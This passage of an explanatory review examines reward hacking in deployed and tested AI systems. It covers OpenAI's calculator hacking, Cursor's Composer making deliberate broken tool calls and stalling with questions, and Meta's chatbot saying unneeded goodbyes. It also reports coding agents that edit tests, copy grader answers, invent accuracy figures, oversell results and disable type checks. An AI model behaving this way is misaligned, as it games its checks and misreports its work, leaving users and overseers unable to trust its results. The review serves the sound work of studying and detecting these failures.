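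It is reasonable to call this a mild reward hack, since the model was by then using a stock phrase to score points for style. Overuse alone would not justify the label, but the audit found a reward that favoured these particular words. There is no such evidence for most of a chatbot's verbal habits, and pretraining could explain them equally well.

The mis-specified reward that favored mentions of goblins applied only to the Nerdy personality. The model's habit of mentioning them elsewhere, as when the default ChatGPT told a user that their oven was a goblin, was a side effect of training on that reward.

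This classification does not depend on whether the habit is harmless, but that did affect how quickly OpenAI acted. The company had measured the 175% rise in November but did not look for the cause until the habit became harder to ignore in GPT-5.4. By then, GPT-5.5 was in training.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 also introduced a habit that OpenAI researchers do call reward hacking. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. If a user asks what a loan will cost over ten years, the model could type the sum into the browsing tool and present the result as if it had looked it up. The number may well be right, but the user would wrongly believe that a source supports it, so a thumbs-up rating would not reveal the problem.

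OpenAI looks for such behaviour by having a second model read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that these monitors found deception in 7.7% of production traffic for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, using samples from A/B tests before release. Those figures cover many kinds of deception, including fabricated facts and invented tool results, so they don't measure how often calculator hacking occurs.

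Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) give separate figures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. (Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the work on simulated users, are among the OpenAI researchers on this study.) The team took real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looked for new kinds. After a release, the team ran the same checks on the new model's actual conversations to test the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, API users and conversations with attached files, so the rates may differ there.

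The audit, applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, found calculator hacking in the simulated replies, which suggests that OpenAI could have caught it before release. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. In real use, they found calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.2 Thinking and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

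Williams and colleagues' simulation had predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled. This was their largest error for that model. They made the final forecast after the release but before looking at the results. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies did not match the version serving customers, and say they have since fixed this. A behaviour that depends on a browsing tool is hard to reproduce unless the tool works as it does in the product.

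The mistake had some practical relevance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at launch, included an early version of this check and concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior", especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking remained rare in absolute terms, but a developer relying on the later forecast would have expected it to almost disappear.

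Researchers outside OpenAI can study the behaviour too. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced the private conversations with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 Thinking showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use. The chats are older than GPT-5.1, so the model can't have been copying the habit from its own earlier replies in them. Across behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, however, predictions from WildChat were much less accurate than for ordinary conversation.

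This evidence shows that the behaviour comes from the model, but not which reward produced it. Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking "a new form of reward hacking" without describing the signal that GPT-5.1 exploited, and Sheahan and Carroll say only that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". A reward for using the web tool, whatever the model did with it, would explain the behaviour. The GPT-5.4 system card tracks what appears to be the same habit under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which hints at a different incentive. If a program gave the reward by checking for tool calls, the model would have been hacking a programmatic reward, unlike in the cases involving human approval. The link to training is therefore weaker than for the goblins, where OpenAI named the reward and compared its scores.

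The monitoring was better suited to detecting calculator hacking than to detecting the goblin habit. Williams and colleagues describe calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases, although mentions of goblins were increasing in the same period. None of their 20 categories concerns style, and a grader that reads one reply at a time has little reason to flag a single mention of a goblin. Comparing word counts between the old and new models' replies to the same conversations would probably have revealed the habit.

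## Products trained on what their users do

OpenAI trained the flattering GPT-4o and the goblin-prone models before releasing them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains its models while customers are using them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor does this with Composer, its model for coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit code to complete a task. It also describes two ways Composer had learned to avoid bad rewards.

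### Learning from behaviour

Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, published an early example. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep talking after a reply, or would ask for a different one. The chatbot generated four replies each time, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers did not update the chatbot itself.

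In a 30-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues found that rewarding replies that kept the conversation going made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention (the share of users still active on day 30) by 12.1%. Rewarding replies that users did not ask to replace made conversations only 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. The researchers did not measure whether the extra use benefited users.

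Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion is worth on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

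A model that maximises this reward makes only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of being accepted. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had to dismiss fewer.

Acceptance rate can be a poor target by itself. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, Copilot, a rival coding assistant, originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but the company realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

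### A new version every five hours

Cursor trains Composer in a repeating cycle that takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the model), turns users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust the model's parameters. It then runs the updated version through a set of tests that includes CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If performance hasn't dropped significantly, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

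The speed matters because the training algorithm needs examples of what the current model does. Responses to an older version reflect behaviour the model may no longer show, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on them would increase the risk of overoptimisation. Even fresh responses are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Composer learns most of its skills before this stage, in simulated coding sessions. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that users would abandon a bad model and give no feedback on it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, adds that a simulation can run the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while a real request produces only one attempt. Failed attempts in simulation also waste only computing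 time instead of giving a customer a bad experience.

Cursor has not published the reward formula. Cassano says only that the company looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. In its product tests, Cursor tracks the fraction of an agent's code that remains after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to interpret users' replies to the agent's first output. Similar measures appear in the A/B test results that Jackson and colleagues report for Composer 1.5:

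| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, margins of error or starting rates. They also don't say whether the first two measures were part of the reward. If they were, reward hacking could also have improved them, just as flattery would have counted in favour of the new GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test. The shorter wait may also explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. When Irvine and colleagues delayed Chai's replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, even though the replies were no worse.

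### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Some calls are invalid, and the software can't act on them. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Because Composer never received a negative reward for these calls, it learned to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

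To see why this worked, suppose for illustration that success earns a reward of +1 and failure earns −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, trying earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is less than the 0 it gets for a discarded attempt.

| Chance of success | Value of trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
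| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |

When broken calls are discarded, a broken call scores better on average than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, it is as bad as certain failure, so trying is better whenever there is any chance of success. A smaller penalty would have fixed only part of the problem. At −0.2, a broken call would still score better on average on tasks with less than a 40% chance of success.

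A model can learn a habit even when its training leaves out every example of it. When an honest attempt fails, training makes the model less likely to try on similar tasks. Since the probabilities of all its possible actions must add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. Nothing in the training data makes broken calls less likely again. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick and broke the calls "deliberately", but this process doesn't require a plan.

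The pressure is probably weaker in simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes sampling a group of attempts at each task. If the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the others in its group, a hard task lowers all the scores and so doesn't discourage trying. A live request has no such group. Jackson and colleagues do not say how their live algorithm adjusts for difficulty, so this is only a possible reason for the hack.

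Users' responses supplied the reward here, but Composer exploited a rule about which examples to keep rather than winning anyone's approval. Unlike coding agents that exploit automated tests, it avoided a bad score without earning a good one. Cursor has not published how often Composer made broken calls, how long the behavior lasted or how the company discovered it. Customers presumably encountered some of the broken calls, because live training uses their responses to deployed checkpoints.

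A negative reward works best when the broken call determines the score for the whole attempt. In a long session with hundreds of tool calls, one error barely changes the final reward, so Cursor added more targeted feedback for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point in the session, listing the available tools. With the hint, the model is less likely to make the wrong call and more likely to make a valid one. Cursor then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

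### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This is harder to identify as a hack, because a question is often the right response. Someone who asks for a faster login page may not have said what they are willing to change, and Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

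With the same invented rewards, an edit with a 30% chance of success is worth −0.4 and a question is worth 0. If the user's answer raises the chance to 80%, the edit is then worth +0.6, and the question was useful. If the answer adds nothing, the edit is still worth −0.4 and another question 0. The model could keep asking without ever doing the work, unless unnecessary questions eventually lower its reward.

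Jackson and colleagues say that "a particular quirk in our reward function" meant that the incentive never reversed, and that the rate of editing would fall steeply if left alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. They don't explain the quirk or the change.

Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which is appropriate because a programmer who is typing loses little if no suggestion appears. But a user who has asked Composer to change some code loses something when it asks a needless question, and Composer's reward did not reflect that loss.

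Avoiding risky edits could also raise the share of edits that persist, one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose Composer receives 100 requests. On 60 of them its edits persist 95% of the time, and on the other 40, which are riskier, they persist half the time. If it edits every time, 77 of 100 edits persist. If it asks questions and never edits on 20 of the risky requests, 67 of 80 edits persist. The persistence rate rises from 77% to 84%, but users get ten fewer lasting edits. Nothing suggests that this produced Composer 1.5's gain of 2.28%, but readers can't rule it out without the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues plot that rate over time but don't report it for the A/B test.

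### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Both of Composer's hacks exploited gaps in the scoring. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hack of a signal that people gave voluntarily. The researchers worked at Meta, whose Meta AI chatbot lets users hold down on a reply to add a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Users do this for about 0.1% of replies.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. People who gave hearts to a share of replies 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation does not show that training a chatbot to earn more hearts will make people return.

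They trained a reward model on one million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they selected the data so that 10% of the replies had one. They tested the reward model by scoring ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and comparing the scores with how each version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. But none of those versions had been trained to get hearts, so the test could not show how reliable the reward model would be once a policy was optimised against it.

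Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' judgements, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
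| Hearts in the live test, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, compared with 100 for the baseline. This 28% increase is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, because the significance test treated every prompt as independent although one person can send many, and the result was not far below the usual threshold (p = 0.034).

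Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward score mean little because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry formula. The aggressive version's drop of 0.25 points corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. That is a modest loss on any single answer, but the aggressive version was worse on average across all the test prompts.

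The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Han and colleagues also found that the aggressive version began to end conversations unnecessarily with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" In one conversation, a user kept typing gibberish and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Users often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, so the policy learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving.

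Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one did not repeat itself in this way. But the moderate version already accounted for more than half of the rise in goodbyes, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

The goodbyes probably earned few extra hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2,080 more replies per 100,000 than the baseline. Even if these unprompted goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, as natural ones did, they would add only about 2 of the 28 extra hearts. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the cheerful tone. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be much of what users want. The reward model was also poor at telling factual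 replies from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for improving tone and style.

This suggests that the unnecessary goodbyes were a hack of the reward model, which wrongly treated the end of a conversation as a cause of approval, while the cheerful tone appealed to the users themselves. Whether the tone counts as a hack depends on whether users would still want it if it made responses somewhat less helpful.

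Han and colleagues limited the hacking by lowering the weight on hearts. For future work, they suggest counting the hearts reward only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness, instead of adding the two rewards together. A goodbye in the middle of a conversation would then get no hearts reward, provided the helpfulness model gave it a low score.

### Whether real users expose hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model "by definition", and that each attempted hack is in effect a bug report.

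A model can hack a reward only where the reward differs from what users want, as it did in Cursor's own examples. The part of the argument about definition is true but doesn't help much, because it assumes there is no such difference. The argument also claims that real users will reveal such a difference sooner than a simulation would. That can happen only if users notice the failure and their reaction reaches either the reward or someone at the company.

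Users could probably see that something had gone wrong when a tool call was broken, but their reactions did not correct the model because Cursor had discarded those examples. Clarifying questions are harder for users to recognise as a problem because each one can look reasonable. Only someone who sees thousands of sessions can tell that the model is editing less and less. Cursor found this hack by monitoring the rate of edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention user complaints.

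Meta's users gave more hearts to the version with the most visible hacking. A heart can show approval, but 99.9% of replies don't get one, so the data don't distinguish annoyed users from indifferent ones. Users in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o also seemed to like a model that the company soon withdrew.

The argument is stronger for programming than for conversation. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and has little reason to keep an edit that doesn't. A person who wants encouragement from a chatbot has no comparable test. But some faults in code, such as security holes, can stay hidden for months. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. An edit that works at first but causes a data leak months later would receive the same reward as a sound one, unless the user spotted the flaw.

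Users also differ in how carefully they check the model's work. Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations by training it on their own interactions. This could help the model learn a team's conventions, but a team that rarely reviews its code would keep more bad edits, and the model would learn that those edits are acceptable. In the simulated-user experiments, a chatbot learned to treat people differently according to what they rewarded, though nobody has reported this in Composer.

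Cursor has also found reward hacking in simulated training by looking at how the model behaved as well as how it scored, as it did with the clarifying questions. During the simulated training of Composer 2, its researchers noticed that the model had started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or using no tool except the terminal. They added rewards to discourage this. Cursor also used monitoring tools to find reward hacking on Composer 2.5's synthetic training tasks, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

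Live training lets a company fix a hack faster once it has found it. Cursor can change the reward and deploy a corrected checkpoint the same day, while OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it traced the goblins to their source. But the same speed lets a new hack reach customers within hours, and the tests Cursor runs before each deployment can stop it only if they measure the behaviour that has changed.

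Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. They also expect it to become clearer, because the user will judge finished work instead of a single edit. That should make it harder for a model to gain by postponing work, but the user will also have more code to check at once.

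## Coding and computer-use agents that satisfy the scorer

Coding agents learn mostly from programmatic rewards, such as whether their code passes its tests. An agent that cheats to get a high score is reward hacking, but not necessarily hacking human feedback. Cursor's Composer was a mixed case because it avoided bad scores by making broken tool calls, and those scores came from users' reactions.

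Suppose a developer supplies three tests and asks an agent for a function that recognises leap years. The function should answer yes for 2024 and no for 2023 and 1900. The agent could write code that answers yes for 2024 and no for every other year. This code passes all three tests and earns the full reward, but it gets 2028 wrong. The agent could also write a function that gets 1900 wrong, then edit the test so that the wrong answer passes.

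*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a set of programming problems in which agents can easily cheat by hardcoding the expected answers or editing the test files. The researchers looked for cheating with tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

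Many cases are less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes an agent that added a condition to the code of Carbon, a date-handling library, because of how a visible test was set up. The condition might also have been right for the library's users. Another agent acknowledged an instruction not to modify the tests, then added its own test file to the test folder. This broke the instruction but didn't obviously raise the agent's score.

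Researchers also define reward hacking differently. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to a test file, even if the agent's answer is correct, but does not count reading the file. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, counts merely reading certain grader files. The same model could therefore have quite different reward hacking rates in the two studies.

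### Early reports and customers' code

Thaman notes that in 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and something resembling it in a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that its staff found and catalogued cases by monitoring the reasoning that models write before they act. METR concluded that the models were "aware that this cheating behavior is not in line with user intentions" and cheated anyway. If so, better instructions alone would not solve the problem.

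The same report describes an agent that METR ran on a few real software tasks. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review. This shows that a test-based reward can leave out much of what reviewers require, but it isn't evidence of cheating, since an agent honestly trying to complete the task can also write such code.

Two studies from 2026 looked for similar behaviour outside researchers' tests, in the work of real programmers. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 sessions, some from Transluce's own use and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. A language model judged each session for "overselling", which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, and "monitor evasion", which means weakening a review or check without permission.

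Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each, recorded them in a file and told the user that it had captured their decisions. In another, the agent considered fixing type errors in some test files but chose to switch off the type checks instead because it was quicker.

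One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. Without that user's cases, the rate would be about 1% of all sessions. The models also did different kinds of work, so Transluce warns against using the results to compare them.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. That is about 18 such episodes per 100 sessions, ten times Transluce's rate for overselling, but Transluce counted only severe cases. The share of episodes involving misreporting grew over the period, although episodes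 of all kinds became less common.

Tang and colleagues could count only the failures that developers noticed and mentioned. Their method therefore misses the agents that mislead people most successfully, because a developer who believes a false claim that everything works will not object to it.

Neither study links the behaviour to a training reward, so neither can show that it is reward hacking. One would expect an agent to weaken checks if it was trained with a program that scores only whether checks pass. Overselling is harder to explain that way, because claiming that all the tests pass doesn't change the score from a program that reruns them. The claim may well please a person who reads only the summary, so human feedback could have encouraged overselling, as it did persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has shown this for coding agents.

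In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, reports that the AIs he uses daily often oversell their work. He cautions that this behaviour is probably more common and more visible in his use because he often gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and lets them work alone for long periods.

### A benchmark with shortcuts

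Thaman built the Reward Hacking Benchmark, published in May 2026, to test whether agents take a shortcut when an honest solution is available. Agents work in a closed environment without internet access. They process data, search logs, speed up programs or reconstruct records from several files, and each type of task has six steps. The instructions describe the job and do not mention cheating or monitoring.

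The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, because an agent can cheat and still deliver the right result. In one task, an agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight actions to do honestly. An o3 agent found the grader's file of answers and copied them in two actions, giving a correct result without searching the log.

In another task, an agent based on DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking program, saw that it never loaded the prediction model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures.

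Thaman tested 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025. Each task had a standard version and a harder one that took more work to solve honestly but offered the same shortcuts. For six of the models, the table gives the share of runs with at least one exploit.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
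| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

None of the 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks, though the rise for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be significant by itself. Honest solutions took a median of 23 actions on the harder tasks, compared with 12 on the standard ones, which made shortcuts relatively more attractive. A model that never cheats on easy tasks may therefore still cheat on hard ones.

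Thaman also joined tasks into chains, where each step depended on the previous step's result. Cheating rose sharply in five-step chains. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data hidden from the agent, so the agent could no longer confirm that its work was good enough.

#### DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero

The two DeepSeek models share their architecture and pretraining. According to Thaman, DeepSeek-V3 was then trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated on 13.9% of standard tasks and V3 on 0.6%, and the gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four types of work.

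This fits the idea that reinforcement learning on programmatic rewards teaches models to look for shortcuts. But R1-Zero also skipped the fine-tuning on example answers that taught V3 how an assistant should behave, and those examples might have discouraged cheating. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Separating the two explanations would require a third model that went through V3's fine-tuning and then R1-Zero's reinforcement learning.

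Other companies' models differ in the same direction. OpenAI's reasoning models cheated on 6.8% to 11.8% of standard tasks, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, although Thaman groups them with models that had reinforcement learning as part of a broader training process. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to make frequent cheating inevitable.

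The sample was also small. Thaman's description implies about 275 observations per model, which means roughly 2 cases for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. Some rates for individual types of work are as low as 0.4%. These can't be simple shares, because one case among 60 to 95 observations would exceed 1%, so they must involve some weighting or more runs than the description suggests. The overall gap between V3 and R1-Zero is large enough to be meaningful despite this problem, but small differences between models are not.

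#### Making cheating harder

Thaman repeated the tests after removing the agents' access to the grader's files and tightening the checks. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so the agents could evidently do most of the work without exploits. These measures worked against the exploits Thaman already knew about, and a more capable agent might find others.

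Among models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of cheating runs contained an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was quicker or more practical. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%.

An agent that has found a shortcut tends to keep using it. In an experiment reported in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in a row and remembered the earlier games. The answer was hidden where they could find it. Agents based on GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to discover this, but once they had cheated, they almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up. An average cheating rate of 10% could therefore mean occasional cheating in every session or constant cheating in one session out of ten.

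### Cheating without training on the task

The CoastRunners program learned its loop while training on that game. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested whether language models would game a reward in an environment they had not trained on. They adapted nine small grid worlds from earlier safety research into text and had four models play 100 rounds of each. Each environment records an observed reward, which serves as the proxy reward, and a hidden reward, which serves as the true reward.

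In the clearest case, the agent should water tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini had an observed reward of 13.26 and a hidden reward of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. GPT-5-mini therefore did better on the proxy (observed reward) but worse on the true standard (hidden reward), which fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

Çağatan and Zhao also highlight a simplified boat race in which GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares, collecting a reward each time it returned to one of them, instead of going round the track. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got an observed reward of 24.07, compared with 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's loop resembles the one in CoastRunners, but it earned less reward than completing laps.

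In a third environment, taking a shortcut lowers the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is watching. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. An agent gaming the reward would have taken the shortcut only when nobody was watching, so these models may not have understood the rule.

Misunderstanding could explain many of the results, because the instructions did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main problem, but the one added sentence closed more than half the gap between the two models, and the rest may reflect a difference in ability. Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. Qwen3-235B-Thinking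 scored well in a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but only because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

The experiment shows that a model can exploit a reward it has never trained on, but not that it can do so without any reinforcement learning, because the companies that made these models had probably already used it to teach them mathematics and programming. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. These models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they stopped exploring before they found the safer one.

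### When cheating changes the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained.

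METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
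| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if those three tasks are excluded. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting it as success measures something other than the skill the task was meant to test. Excluding it can leave some tasks with no data. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on some of the most informative long tasks that METR had no other data for them.

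METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of competing models. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

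METR thought OpenAI would probably notice more dangerous tendencies, because the cheating was fairly obvious and OpenAI had noticed and reported similar incidents itself. But METR would worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Some later models show much less reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In early December 2026, it listed results for 20 models, including 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

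Some figures in press coverage were much higher. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* both give 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. iAfrica based its article on TechCrunch's reporting, so the two accounts may not be independent.

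An average over scenarios gives little information about where the cheating occurs. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. For someone whose work resembled that scenario, the model would be much less reliable than its score suggests. Likewise, a score of 62.8% could result from frequent cheating in every scenario, or from constant cheating in about 16 and none in the rest.

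Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes a low score more credible. But outsiders also can't examine what counted as cheating or repeat the test. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia also makes AI models, though iAfrica lists them among the worst for reward hacking.

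The low scores for GPT-6.2 can't settle METR's worry, because METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, and a low rate of detected cheating could reflect either better behaviour or better concealment. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally did, except for OpenAI's models. ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that can't be solved honestly, showed the same trend, except for Anthropic's models. On the SpecBench benchmark, more capable models cheated less.

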